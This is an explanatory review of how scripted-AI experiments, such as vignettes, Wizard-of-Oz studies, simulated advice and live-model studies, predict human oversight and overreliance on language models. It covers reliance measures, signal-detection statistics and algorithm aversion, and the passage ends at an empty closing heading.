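# How well scripted-AI experiments predict human oversight of real language models

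## What scripted-AI experiments are and why researchers use them

A scripted-AI experiment is a study of how people respond to an artificial intelligence (AI) whose behaviour comes from the researchers or a hidden person instead of a working model. Some participants read a story about an AI and say what they would do. Others receive advice that a researcher wrote in advance and labelled "AI". These experiments go back at least to the early 1970s, and they supply much of the evidence on when people trust machines, follow their advice or notice their mistakes. That evidence is now also relevant to human oversight of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In human oversight, a person checks a model's output or actions and can reject or correct them.

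Suppose an editor at a reference publisher asks a chatbot when the Suez Canal opened, and the chatbot answers 1859, the year digging began. The canal opened in 1869. The editor exercises oversight by looking up the date and striking it out. Trust is an attitude, such as the editor's belief that the chatbot usually gets dates right, while reliance is behavior, such as printing the chatbot's date. Printing this date is also overreliance because it is wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to let an automated aid replace one's own checking, as when an editor who would have looked up a colleague's date prints 1859 because a machine supplied it. The term also covers missing an error because the aid didn't flag it, as when software that marks doubtful dates leaves this one unmarked and the editor never checks it.

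How much people trust an AI can differ from how much they rely on it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of experiments on AI advice, point out that a person may distrust a system and still have to rely on it. In an online study with 300 people, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, found only a weak correlation between the trust people reported and their reliance on the AI's suggestions. They also distinguish an AI that advises a person who makes the decision from an AI that makes the decision while a person watches for anomalies and steps in. Oversight of a model that acts on its own looks more like the second arrangement, but their study, like most of the experiments described below, uses an AI that advises.

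### One question, six experiments

A researcher who wants to know whether editors catch the wrong canal date can set up the study in at least six ways.

In a vignette study, participants read about someone using an AI instead of using one themselves. They might read that an editor consulted an AI about the canal, perhaps with a line about how often the AI is right, and then say whether they would print the date or check it. The researcher controls every word of the story but learns only what people say. *In AI We Trust?* (2019), a large example, varied seven features of a decision process, including the stakes and the transparency. Each feature had two versions, giving 2⁷ = 128 possible scenarios, which were assembled from prewritten sentences and given to 362 people to rate. Researchers still use the format. *Position* (2026), a paper on aligning AI with human reasoning, asked 150 respondents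 to read descriptions of AI systems that reason like humans, reason like machines or hide their reasoning, and to say which they preferred for various tasks.

In a Wizard-of-Oz study, the participant types a question into what appears to be a working chatbot, and a hidden person types the answer. According to *Wizard of Oz Experimentation for Language Technology Applications* (2024), Erdmann and Neal tested a self-service airline ticket kiosk this way in 1971, and Kelley named the technique in 1983 after using it to imitate a calendar program that took instructions in ordinary language. The researcher tells the hidden person how to behave, but that person may not follow the instructions exactly. Jansen and Colombo (2022), in *Wizard of Errors*, asked ten design students to play an image-recognition system that was right half the time. The students averaged 59% accuracy, even though they could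 see a running accuracy score on the screen.

The definition in *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) includes experiments where the wizard, the person imitating the system, does so only in part. Some wizards do very little. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), for example, a confederate played participants prerecorded messages in a robotic voice, in a predetermined order.

A simulated AI needs no hidden person. The participant sees the canal question with a box beneath it that reads "AI answer: 1859". The researcher wrote or selected all the answers in the session in advance, and so knows which ones are wrong. The participant can accept or overrule the answer but cannot ask follow-up questions. Researchers use the term "Wizard of Oz" inconsistently. Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, use it for any study in which researchers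 make up the model's output by hand, and Spillner and colleagues use it for their own system while noting that no human wizard took part.

With pre-generated output, the researcher asks a real model the canal question beforehand, saves the reply and shows it to every participant. The model writes the reply, including any mistakes in it, but the researcher still chooses which replies to show and therefore how many of them are wrong.

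In a laboratory experiment with a live model, participants type their own questions, and can ask "are you sure?" and get a different date. The researcher chooses the model, its instructions, the task and the time allowed, but cannot guarantee that the model will ever give the wrong date, 1859. A good model will nearly always give the correct one, 1869, which leaves the editor no error to catch. *HARP* (Zhu, Weatherwax and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform meant to restore some control. The researcher fixes the model's prompt, tone, response length and other settings for each group of participants, but the model still writes its own replies.

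Finally, researchers can study the editor using the model on an ordinary workday, with a deadline and other things to do. The researchers may control who gets access to the model, or only observe. The editor sees whatever the model produces, and nobody has marked the wrong answers in advance, so someone has to identify them afterwards.

### A taxonomy, and two designs that strain it

Alekseev and Strobel (2026), in *A taxonomy of AI experiments*, sort experiments into four types by asking three questions in order. They are interested in how sophisticated the AI is, but they consider that judgement too subjective and too technical to classify by. They instead base the questions on a simpler test, which is whether someone developed the AI exclusively for a research study.

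1. Is the AI only a label? If so, the experiment is conceptual.
2. If not, did someone implement the AI exclusively for a study? If so, the experiment is stylised.
3. If not, does the experiment take place in a controlled environment? If so, it is quasi-natural. If people use the AI in its normal setting, it is natural.

Alekseev and Strobel then rate each type from one to four stars on naturalness and control. Naturalness is how closely the AI and its setting resemble those outside the study, and control is how far the researcher can determine the AI's features.

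| Type | Naturalness | Control | The canal question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | 1 | not applicable | Vignette |
| Stylised | 2 | 3 | Simulated AI, roughly |
| Quasi-natural | 3 | 2 | Live model in the laboratory |
| Natural | 4 | 1 | Live model at work |

Among the types of experiment that involve an actual AI, each increase in naturalness comes with one star less for control. The stars are the two economists' estimates for a typical study, not measurements, and they don't rank the types by quality. For example, a conceptual experiment was the only sensible way to ask people whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. And the results of a natural experiment, such as a study of more than 5,000 customer-support workers whose employer introduced an assistant built on GPT-3, may not apply well to other workplaces.

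Wizard-of-Oz studies are hard to classify. They contain no AI, so under the first question they belong with the vignettes, where "AI" is only a label. But the two differ in the respect that matters for oversight. A person chatting with a hidden operator sees an answer on the screen and can catch or miss a mistake in it, while a person reading a vignette has nothing to check. One could instead count the operator as an AI implemented for the study, which would make the experiment stylised. But the main advantage of stylised experiments is tight control over an algorithm, and a Wizard-of-Oz study has no algorithm. These studies may fit poorly because economists do not deceive their subjects, and Wizard-of-Oz studies depend on deception.

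Alekseev and Strobel's classification also puts pre-generated output in an odd category. They classify as quasi-natural an experiment by Leib and colleagues, whose subjects read advice from the language model GPT-J and then chose whether to act dishonestly in a die-rolling game. This fits their test, because GPT-J's developers did not build it for that study. But the same category includes an experiment in which management consultants did their tasks with GPT-4's help. Unlike the dice players, who could only read the advice, the consultants could question the model and try again. The category's two-star rating for control suits the consultants' experiment but is much too low for saved text, where a researcher can fix every word that people see. In studying how well people supervise a model, whether the model can respond to them matters at least as much as who built it and why.

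### Why researchers script

The most direct reason to script an AI is to control its errors. In *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient richest in carbohydrates with one that was low in carbohydrates but similar in flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements, and it identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. The researchers simulated the AI instead of training a model because they wanted control over "the type and prevalence of error".

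The researchers set both the number and the type of the AI's errors. Participants answered questions in blocks of 13, the first of them for practice, and three of the remaining twelve came with a wrong suggestion. In each wrong suggestion, the AI overlooked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and proposed replacing the second-highest, which on these plates was a low-carbohydrate food. The researchers faked the food recognition, but the suggested substitutes came from a lookup table they had computed from a database of flavour molecules. It ranked each candidate by a combination of flavour similarity and carbohydrate reduction.

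The researchers knew which suggestions were wrong, so they could compare people who saw a wrong suggestion with people who judged the same plates without an AI. Participants without an AI found the right ingredient on those plates 49% of the time. That fell to 8% when the wrong suggestion and its explanation appeared immediately, and was 27% under designs that pushed people to think, for instance by asking for their own answer first or making them wait 30 seconds. Overreliance, the share of wrong suggestions that people followed, was 64% with the immediate suggestion and 48% with the designs that pushed people to think. Participants' average trust in the AI, rated on a five-point scale, was 3.91 and 3.72 respectively, too small a difference to be reliable. This comparison would have been much harder to run with a live model that made mistakes at unpredictable moments.

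Researchers sometimes script an AI's advice because a real model would be too accurate for their study. Spillner and colleagues asked people to predict which university students would drop out. In a trial run, people got about 70% right, while even simple machine-learning models exceeded 95% on the same data. The best policy with such a model is to accept all its advice, which leaves no judgement to study. So the researchers drew 15 cases and made the AI wrong on four of them, giving it an accuracy of 73%.

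Scripting also gives every participant the same material. A generative model can answer the same question differently for two people, so a difference between groups may come from the answers they happened to see. Park, Dillmann and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in the Lab*, had this problem in their own studies of in-car assistants and image generators. In one of the car studies, scores on a standard usability questionnaire often reflected the assistant's delays and hallucinations (plausible but false statements) rather than the interface it was supposed to measure. Pre-generated output is a common remedy, but Park and colleagues warn that scripted responses can also remove the open-ended behaviour that defines these systems, and that human wizards reply slowly and have gaps in their expertise.

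Lai and colleagues note that a made-up AI also spares researchers the technical development, but that an unrealistic one can undermine the results. Avoiding that development was a strong reason for years, since few psychology laboratories could build a system that recognised food in photographs. In *The AI behind the curtain*, a blog post on experimental practice, Collins (2026) argues that language models have weakened this reason, because a working AI is now easy to get for almost any task. A researcher who uses one gives up control. Collins's argument seems right, so convenience explains the use of a made-up AI better in a 2019 experiment than in a 2026 one.

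The last reason for scripting an AI is that the real system may not exist yet. Designers use Wizard-of-Oz studies to find out how people would respond to a product before anyone has trained the model for it. Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020), in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, hired five customer-support professionals to play a chatbot because they wanted a performance strong enough for their result to hold as models improved. This purpose is a poor fit for research on oversight, because someone standing in for a better machine has little reason to make mistakes, and researchers can't test whether people catch errors if there are none. Jansen and Colombo cite a finding by Riek that only 3.7% of Wizard-of-Oz studies of human-robot interaction include deliberate errors.

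### How common simulation is

Raees and Papangelis give the most useful recent count of studies that simulate the AI. From 729 search results, they kept 22 papers that measured appropriate reliance, meaning that people follow AI advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. They classify the AI as simulated in seven of these papers (32%, though the review's text gives 33%) and actual in the other 15. An earlier survey by Lai and colleagues, which covers AI-assisted decisions more broadly, lists 11 studies with a made-up AI. That survey covers over 80 papers according to its methods section and over 100 according to its abstract, so the share is at most about one in seven.

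The two figures come from different samples, so they do not show that simulation is becoming more common. The gap may exist because a study of overreliance needs a known supply of wrong answers, which simulation provides. The newer count excludes vignette studies because Raees and Papangelis required measures of behaviour. Alekseev and Strobel examined the papers in two earlier reviews and found that conceptual experiments peaked in the 2010s and have declined since.

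An "actual" AI in these counts is rarely a chatbot. The models that Raees and Papangelis list are mostly classifiers and statistical predictors, such as support vector machines, regressions, and BERT, an older language model that one study used to judge hotel reviews. Participants typically accept or reject a single label, and in 20 of the 22 papers they were laypeople or crowd workers. Raees and Papangelis say that generative AI may need different measures, because its output often has no single right answer. Most people who supervise a chatbot have a harder job than the editor with the canal date, because they have to find the one wrong date in a page of fluent prose.

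## What it would mean for a scripted experiment to predict oversight

In a hypothetical version of the canal experiment, participants accept 60% of the wrong dates a simulated AI gives them. They accept 45% when a warning that the AI makes mistakes appears above each answer. A researcher could use this result to make three claims about editors who work with a live model.

The boldest claim is that editors will accept about 60% of the live model's wrong dates, or 45% with a warning (the level of overreliance). A more modest claim is that the warning will cut overreliance by about 15 percentage points, whatever the starting level (the size of the treatment effect). The most modest claim is only that the warning will cut overreliance (the direction of the effect). The table shows three results that a later study with a live model might find.

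| | No warning | Warning | Effect | What the scripted study got right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted AI | 60% | 45% | −15 points | |
| Live model, case A | 30% | 15% | −15 points | Size and direction |
| Live model, case B | 30% | 28% | −2 points | Direction |
| Live model, case C | 30% | 35% | +5 points | Nothing |

Even in case A, the warning's effect is the same for both AIs only when measured in percentage points. The warning reduces overreliance by a quarter with the scripted AI and by half with the live model. If it reduced overreliance by a quarter in both cases, the live figure would fall from 30% to 22.5% rather than 15%. So anyone who claims that an effect size carries over has to specify whether it is measured in percentage points or as a proportion.

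A hospital that wants to know whether its doctors will catch a model's mistakes needs a scripted experiment to predict the level of oversight, such as the share of mistakes caught. A designer deciding whether a warning is worth the annoyance needs it to predict the size of the warning's effect. A psychologist testing whether warnings make people more careful may need only the direction of that effect.

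Kessler and Vesterlund (2015), in *The External Validity of Laboratory Experiments*, argue that most laboratory experiments in economics need to get only the direction of an effect right. They borrow a framework from Falk and Heckman, in which an outcome Y depends on the factor under study, X₁, and on everything else that matters, X₂ to Xₙ. For the size of an effect to carry over, the effect of X₁ must not depend on the other factors, and Y must change linearly with X₁. For the direction to carry over, Y only has to keep moving the same way as X₁ rises, and changes in the other factors must not reverse that direction. A warning is either present or absent, so it meets the linearity condition automatically, but the size of its effect carries over only if the warning changes Y by the same amount whatever the other factors are.

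*Elements of External Validity* (Egami and Hartman, 2023), a framework for judging whether causal findings apply elsewhere, also treats the size and direction of an effect separately, and its appendix gives separate statistical methods for each. Kessler and Vesterlund's defence works well for experiments on general principles of behaviour, but it helps much less with oversight, where people often want to know how many errors will get through.

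### Why matching averages do not show matching effects

Matching average results between a scripted AI and a live model on the same task may not be enough to validate scripted experiments that test a treatment. A similar problem arises in economics, where experimenters usually pay participants according to their choices. Several recent studies found no significant difference in average answers when the payment was only hypothetical, and some researchers have concluded that they can stop paying. *Identifying the Impact of Hypothetical Stakes on Experimental Outcomes and Treatment Effects* (Fitzgerald, 2024) shows that this conclusion does not follow for experiments that test a treatment.

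The argument uses an experiment that randomly varies both the treatment and the stakes:

Y = α + β₁D + β₂S + β₃(D × S) + error

Here D is 1 for people who receive the treatment and 0 for the rest, and S is 1 for people who face hypothetical stakes. The treatment changes the outcome by β₁ when the stakes are real and by β₁ + β₃ when they are hypothetical, so hypothetical stakes distort the average treatment effect only if β₃ is not zero. Comparing average outcomes under real and hypothetical stakes instead measures β₂ + pβ₃, where p is the share of people who receive the treatment. β₂ can cancel pβ₃ or make the sum large by itself, so the sum doesn't show whether β₃ is zero. An experiment without a treatment provides no information about β₃.

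Fitzgerald writes about payment, so applying the argument to scripted AI experiments is an extension. The algebra still works if S marks a live model instead of hypothetical stakes. Suppose the warning reduces overreliance from 60% to 45% with the scripted AI and from 54% to 51% with the live model, and half the participants in each group see it. Average overreliance is then 52.5% in both groups. In the equation, β₂ is −6 and β₃ is +12, so the difference between the averages is −6 + ½ × 12 = 0. A researcher who compared only the averages would call the scripted AI a faithful substitute, although the warning's effect is only a fifth as large with the live model. In Case A, by contrast, the averages differ by 30 points but the warning has the same effect in both groups.

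Fitzgerald re-analysed three experiments that varied both a treatment and the stakes. In one, by Ceccato and colleagues, participants divided five euros between themselves and a stranger. The money started either in their own envelope or in the stranger's. Hypothetical stakes raised the average share given away by 9.3 percentage points. They changed the effect of the starting envelope by 9.5 points in the opposite direction, though the estimate is imprecise enough that the true change could be zero. In another, by Fang and colleagues, hypothetical stakes made people 18 percentage points more likely to choose to buy a yogurt but did not detectably change the effect of shopping in virtual reality.

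In a vaccination study by Campos-Mercade and colleagues, which Fitzgerald also cites, people's stated willingness to get vaccinated was strongly correlated with whether they did. Yet an incentive based on donations lowered stated willingness and raised actual vaccination, so even the direction of the effect differed. A few examples can't show how often this happens, but they do show that a good match on one measure doesn't rule it out.

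The direct test for oversight is a four-group experiment that compares a scripted AI with a live model, each with and without the warning. Comparing published scripted studies with published live ones is weaker, because the two sets may also differ in their participants and tasks. But the direct test needs many participants. Fitzgerald cites a calculation that if a difference between effects is half as large as the effect itself, detecting the difference takes eight times as many observations as detecting the effect. A team that needs 400 people to detect the warning's effect would need 3,200 to detect that a live model halves it. Small comparisons will therefore often show no significant difference even if the effects differ, so that result is not evidence that they match.

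### Measures of reliance and error detection

Researchers put numbers on reliance in several ways, and a result can carry over on one measure and fail on another. When a person can either follow an AI's answer or override it, there are four outcomes. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, set out how they relate to accuracy. A person can follow correct advice (correct adherence), override correct advice (detrimental override), follow wrong advice (detrimental adherence) or override wrong advice (corrective override). If each is a share of all decisions and there are only two possible answers, then:

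- AI accuracy = correct adherence + detrimental override
- Final accuracy = correct adherence + corrective override
- Overreliance = detrimental adherence ÷ (detrimental adherence + corrective override)

Final accuracy minus AI accuracy equals the share of all answers with corrective overrides minus the share with detrimental overrides. So a human checker improves on the AI only by correcting more of its answers than they make wrong.

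*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) asked 240 people whether the prices of 16 used cars were reasonable or too high. GPT-5.1 had written advice on each car beforehand, and the researchers chose cars so that the advice was right 75% of the time. Some participants saw only the overall verdict. Others saw a full display, with separate verdicts based on the photographs and the specifications and an explanation for each verdict. The last four rows of the table use conditional rates and the signal-detection formulas below the table.

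| | Verdict only | Full display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct adherence | 50.8% | 58.0% |
| Detrimental override | 24.2% | 17.0% |
| Detrimental adherence | 14.1% | 16.1% |
| Corrective override | 10.9% | 8.9% |
| Final accuracy | 61.8% | 66.9% |
| Wrong advice overridden (H) | 43.8% | 35.4% |
| Correct advice overridden (F) | 32.2% | 22.6% |
| Discrimination (d′) | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| Reluctance to override (c) | 0.31 | 0.56 |

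Both groups were less accurate than the AI alone, which was 75% accurate. The full display raised accuracy by 5.1 points but also raised overreliance from 56% to 65%. Whether the display appears to help therefore depends on which of the two measures a study reports.

Two studies can also report very different levels of "overreliance" just because they use different denominators. With the verdict alone, detrimental adherence was 14.1% of all decisions but 56% of decisions where the advice was wrong. Raees and Papangelis list another version of overreliance for studies in which people answer both before and after seeing the advice. It is the share of initial disagreements with the AI in which people changed a correct answer to a wrong one.

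Signal detection theory separates how well people tell wrong outputs from correct ones and how willing they are to flag anything. Let H be the share of wrong outputs that a person flags and F the share of correct outputs that the person flags. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. The two measures are:

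d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

A d′ of zero means that the person flags correct and wrong outputs at the same rate. Someone who flags 69% of wrong outputs and 31% of correct ones has a d′ of about 1. A positive c means that the person is reluctant to flag outputs, and a negative c means that they flag them readily.

Overreliance is 1 − H, so a fall in overreliance could reflect either better judgement or general suspicion. In the invented experiment, the warning raised H from 40% to 55%. If it also raised F from 10% to 18%, d′ would stay at about 1.0 while c fell from 0.77 to 0.39. The warning would have made people more suspicious without making them better at spotting errors. The used-car display, by contrast, made people more willing to go along with the AI, and Mishra and colleagues found no sign that it helped them tell good advice from bad.

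Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) draw a similar distinction in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They compare a person's score with that of an ideal decision-maker who follows the AI equally often. Any shortfall therefore comes from following the AI in the wrong cases rather than from following it too often or too rarely.

For numerical answers, researchers often use weight of advice. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), which includes an experiment on apartment prices, defines it as:

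Weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |advice − first estimate|

An editor who first guesses 1849, sees the AI's answer of 1859 and settles on 1854 has a weight of advice of 0.5. The weight would be 1 if the editor adopted the AI's answer and 0 if the editor kept the first guess. If the editor moved away from the advice, to 1844, the formula would still give 0.5 because it ignores the direction of the move. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021) uses a version without the absolute values, which would give −0.5. Neither version works when the first guess equals the advice.

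Weight of advice measures influence without using the correct answer. If the AI had correctly said 1869 and the editor had again moved halfway, from 1849 to 1859, the result would still be 0.5. Such a measure is useful in research on pension choices. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a hypothetical pension among eleven products, then showed them one of two fixed portfolios that a GPT model had recommended. After seeing it, 81% revised their choice, and nearly all of these moved towards the recommendation, covering about half the distance on average. No portfolio was uniquely correct, so the study can measure how far advice moves people but not whether they catch mistakes.

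To compare effects across studies with different scales, researchers divide by the spread of scores. Cohen's d for two groups with means M₁ and M₂, standard deviations s₁ and s₂, and n₁ and n₂ members is:

d = (M₁ − M₂) ÷ s, where s = √{[(n₁ − 1)s₁² + (n₂ − 1)s₂²] ÷ (n₁ + n₂ − 2)}

Hedges' g corrects a slight upward bias in small samples:

g ≈ d × [1 − 3 ÷ (4(n₁ + n₂) − 9)]

In the used-car study, the 5.1-point gain in accuracy corresponds to a d of 0.42. Comparing this d with those from other studies can mislead, because d depends on the spread in participants' scores, which depends on the study's design. Mishra and colleagues found almost no stable differences in accuracy between participants, so nearly all the spread came from measuring each person's accuracy on only 16 cars. With 64 cars each, the spread would roughly halve, and the same 5.1-point gain would give roughly twice the d.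 Two studies can therefore have the same d but different effects in percentage points, or the reverse.

A trust rating measures an attitude rather than any of these things. Calculating H and F requires a count of what the person flagged and a record of which outputs were wrong, and weight of advice requires two estimates. An editor who rates the chatbot four out of five but checks every date because the publisher insists on it may have an H near 100%, while a colleague who gives the same rating and checks nothing has an H of zero. A researcher can calculate a standardised effect size from trust ratings, but it will only measure the effect on trust.

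### Five premises

The extension from money to AI has one complication. A researcher can change the payment and leave the rest of an experiment alone. Replacing a scripted AI with a live model may change the errors, their frequency and the participant's ability to reply, all at once. If the warning then works less well, the experiment doesn't say why. It helps to split the inference from scripted to live results into five premises:

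1. People do what they say they would do.
2. People treat a pretend AI like a working one.
3. Planted errors, which researchers write or instruct a model to make, resemble the natural errors that a model makes unprompted.
4. Error frequency, the share of outputs that are wrong, does not change how people check.
5. Reading a fixed answer resembles conversing with a model.

Not every design needs all five premises. Only studies that ask people to predict their own behaviour, such as vignette studies, depend on those predictions being correct. Wizard-of-Oz studies usually let participants converse, so they don't need the premise about fixed answers. Pre-generated output can contain natural errors, but the researchers still choose how many to show.

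If any premise that a study needs is false, its estimate of the level of overreliance is in doubt. The treatment effect stays the same if the false premise shifts overreliance by the same amount with and without the warning. The effect changes size if one condition shifts more than the other, and it changes direction if that difference runs against the effect and is larger than it.

All three claims can fail for a vignette study if people don't do what they say they would. Many participants may say that they would check the canal date, because that is the responsible answer, and then not check it at work. A warning in the story could prompt more of them to give the responsible answer without changing anyone's behaviour. The vaccination study shows that what people say and what they do can even move in opposite directions. The usual vignette study also can't measure d′, because its participants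 have no outputs to flag.

Participants' disbelief in a scripted AI distorts results less when it only makes them indifferent. Suppose a quarter of participants suspect the AI is fake and click through without reading. A warning cannot affect them, so its measured effect is three-quarters of its effect on everyone else. The experiment gets the level of oversight and the size of the effect wrong, but the direction of the effect right. Disbelief is a bigger problem for treatments that work by changing beliefs about the AI, such as a statement of its accuracy. The effect of making people wait 30 seconds before they see the advice should depend less on whether they think the AI is real.

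If planted errors differ from natural ones, H and d′ may be too high or too low, because participants are looking for a different kind of mistake. The treatment effect also won't carry over to natural errors if the treatment helps with only one kind. A reminder to check the arithmetic would help people catch a planted sum that doesn't add up, but not a court case that a model had invented. It might even make them less likely to notice the invented case by drawing their attention to the sums. The experiment would then show that the reminder helps, when it actually makes people worse at catching natural errors like this one.

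An experiment's error rate may not match a real model's, because experiments need enough errors to measure. The AI was wrong about a quarter of the time in the used-car study and in the meal and student-dropout studies described earlier. If people check less when errors are rare, they will accept a larger share of the mistakes of a model that errs once in a hundred answers. The direction of a warning's effect seems safer to predict from these experiments than its size. When errors are rare, the effect could shrink, because people rarely see the warning confirmed, or grow, because people without the warning have stopped checking.

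Accuracy depends on how often the AI is wrong, even if people check it in exactly the same way. If H and F in the used-car study stayed fixed, the full display's 5.1-point gain would grow to about 9 points with an AI that was wrong 1% of the time, and would disappear with one that was wrong slightly more than half the time. Researchers who want to apply a result to another model should therefore report H and F as well as accuracy.

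Using fixed answers limits what researchers can measure and may also change how people behave. In a conversation, an editor can ask the model whether it is sure about 1859. The model may correct itself or defend the date, so overreliance could rise or fall, and a warning might matter more because it prompts the editor to ask. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) points out that the usual measures assume a single decision and a known right answer. People who work with a language model ask again, edit, and keep only some of its sentences. The paper suggests tracking how much of the model's text people adopt at each turn, but this can't be measured in a study where people accept or reject one answer. To compare even the direction of an effect, researchers need an outcome that exists in both settings, such as whether the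 wrong date is published.

Failures can also cancel out. In a scripted study, planted errors that are unusually hard to catch would increase overreliance, while frequent errors that kept people alert would reduce it. The result might match a live study by luck, but it would stop matching when the model or its error rate changed.

All five premises also assume a fixed group of participants. Egami and Hartman treat populations as a separate dimension of external validity, alongside treatments, outcomes and contexts. All five could hold for crowd workers judging used cars, and the result could still be wrong for radiologists.

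## Whether people do what they say they would do with AI advice

Editors in a vignette study might say they would print a colleague's date for a canal rather than a chatbot's. That answer helps to predict oversight only if the same editors would side with the colleague at work. Researchers have studied preferences between humans and algorithms using vignettes, ratings, choices with money at stake, and measures of how much people change their minds. Some experiments record both an opinion and an action, so they can test whether people do what they say they would.

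### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Algorithm aversion is a preference for human judgement over an algorithm's, typically when the algorithm is more accurate. Algorithm appreciation is the opposite preference. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2025) also describes a softer form of aversion, in which people prefer a human in the abstract, without clear evidence about which performs better. Vignette studies usually measure this softer form.

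In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran five studies in which people bet on forecasts. Participants predicted how well business students had done, based on their application files, in three studies, and how US states ranked by number of airline passengers in the other two. A statistical model made the same predictions. In four of the studies, the researchers varied which forecasts participants could compare with the true results before betting: the model's, a human's, both, or neither. Participants then chose whether the model or the human (usually themselves) would determine their bonus, which could reach $10 in the student task and $1 in the airline task.

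The model was the better bet in every study, because the humans' average error was 15–29% larger than the model's in forecasts about students and 90–97% larger in forecasts about airline passengers. Yet people who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to bet on it than people who had not. This held even for those who had seen it beat the human, though in one of the four studies the gap for this group could be due to chance. Seeing the human's larger errors did not reliably make people less likely to bet on the human.

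This aversion showed in participants' behaviour, since it cost them money. The researchers had also built a real model from data, so its mistakes were natural rather than scripted, although participants could not question it about them.

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found the opposite preference by changing little more than the label on the advice. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received the advice "163 pounds" (the true weight was 164) and guessed again. Some participants read that the advice was the average estimate of people in an earlier study, and others that an algorithm had calculated it from those people's estimates. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm took an average. Weight of advice, the share of the distance from their first guess to the advice that people moved, averaged 0.45 with the algorithm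 label and 0.30 with the human one (d = 0.42). The algorithm label also increased the weight of advice when people forecast song rankings (0.37 against 0.21) and how a stranger would judge a potential date (0.38 against 0.26).

These results are also behavioural. They are consistent with the earlier ones because Logg and colleagues' participants had no feedback on how good the advice was, whereas the aversion in the betting studies appeared after people had seen the model err. Logg and colleagues also reused the airline task without showing anyone's past performance. The algorithm was chosen by 88% of people betting on either it or another participant, and by 66% of those betting on either it or themselves. Logg and colleagues point out that later papers often cite the 2015 studies as proof of a general aversion to algorithms, which Dietvorst and colleagues had not claimed.

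Feedback does not always turn people against algorithms. In *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts*, Harvey and De Baets note that studies of time-series forecasting, where people predict future values from past ones, have found the reverse. They set out to test one possible reason, which is that the forecasting studies measured how far people followed advice, while the studies that found feedback turned people against algorithms asked them to choose between two sources.

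### Opinions of an AI and reliance on it

The best-known results for and against algorithms both measure behaviour, so their conflict does not show that people act differently from what they say. Studies that record both what people say and what they do are more informative. Dietvorst and colleagues asked participants to rate their confidence in the model's forecasts and in the human's from 1 to 5. People who rated the model higher were more likely to have bet on it. But most people who rated the two equally bet on the human, particularly if they had seen the model perform.

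In the first study, people who had seen both sets of forecasts rated the model 2.63 on average and themselves 2.66. Across the studies, people who had seen the model perform bet on the human most of the time, though a researcher with only these ratings might have predicted an even split. Participants gave their ratings after betting, so they could have adjusted them to fit their bets. If they did, ratings taken beforehand would have predicted the bets even less well.

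Whether people rely on an AI can also depend on what they think of the alternative, which a question about the AI alone doesn't measure. In another of the five studies, the researchers paid some participants for every forecast within 20 percentiles of the truth, and paid others for forecasts within 5 percentiles or according to their average error. Those with the 20-percentile target were less likely to bet on the model. They had about the same confidence in the model as the others (2.84 against 2.73) but more confidence in themselves (3.20 against 2.67). Similarly, Logg and colleagues' participants rated the algorithm almost equally whether the alternative was another participant (3.80) or themselves (3.72), yet the share who bet on it was 22 percentage points lower when the alternative was themselves. An editor checking a chatbot's date also chooses between the AI and their own judgment,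 so asking only about the chatbot would miss how confident the editor is in their own memory of canal history.

*Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2023) compared the advice people said they preferred with how they used advice in two studies of geopolitical forecasting. People said they preferred human advice on politics and algorithmic advice on economics. In the second study, they preferred a combination of the two to either alone. These preferences did not affect how persuasive the advice was. People responded mainly to how far the advice was from their own first forecast and how confident the advisor was relative to them.

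*How do Humans Interact with Algorithms?* analyses a randomised trial of algorithmic advice for people choosing prescription drug insurance. Consumers whom the researchers predicted would respond more to the advice were less likely to seek it. This finding depends on the prediction being right, since nobody can observe how people would have reacted to advice they never requested.

Specialists can also misjudge behaviour from a description. Logg and colleagues showed 119 academic researchers the materials from the dating experiment and asked them to predict its results. More accurate predictions gave them a better chance of a $100 bonus. On average, the researchers expected participants to give human advice 14 percentage points more weight than the algorithm's, but participants had given it 11 points less. The researchers were predicting other people's behaviour rather than their own, so this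 is only indirect evidence about vignettes.

Ordinary people's stated views on this subject agree with the researchers' guess. Sunstein and Gaffe describe a 2019 study by Castelo and colleagues in which people strongly preferred human advice on romantic partners and mistrusted an algorithm's. In Logg and colleagues' dating experiment, people followed the algorithm more. The tasks differ, since one involves recommending a partner and the other guessing how a stranger would rate a photograph, but the contrast is consistent with people voicing more aversion than they act on.

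Logg and Schlund's 2024 working paper, *A Simple Explanation Reconciles "Algorithm Aversion" and "Algorithm Appreciation"*, mainly examines the difference between hypothetical and actual judgements. According to Sunstein and Gaffe, it found that people use algorithmic advice more consistently when they make actual judgements than when they respond to hypothetical ones. Sunstein and Gaffe imagine a survey in which people prefer human judgement for screening travellers at a border, but they doubt that an official with an accurate algorithm would actually refuse to use it. They leave open whether the gap between hypothetical and real decisions is similar in all situations.

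The explanation is plausible for much of the literature, but it can't account for Dietvorst and colleagues' participants, who rejected a better model in real choices with their own bonuses at stake. Where the gap exists, vignette studies would make people look more sceptical of AI than they are in practice, and so would probably understate how often people overseeing AI accept its mistakes.

### What the vignettes add up to

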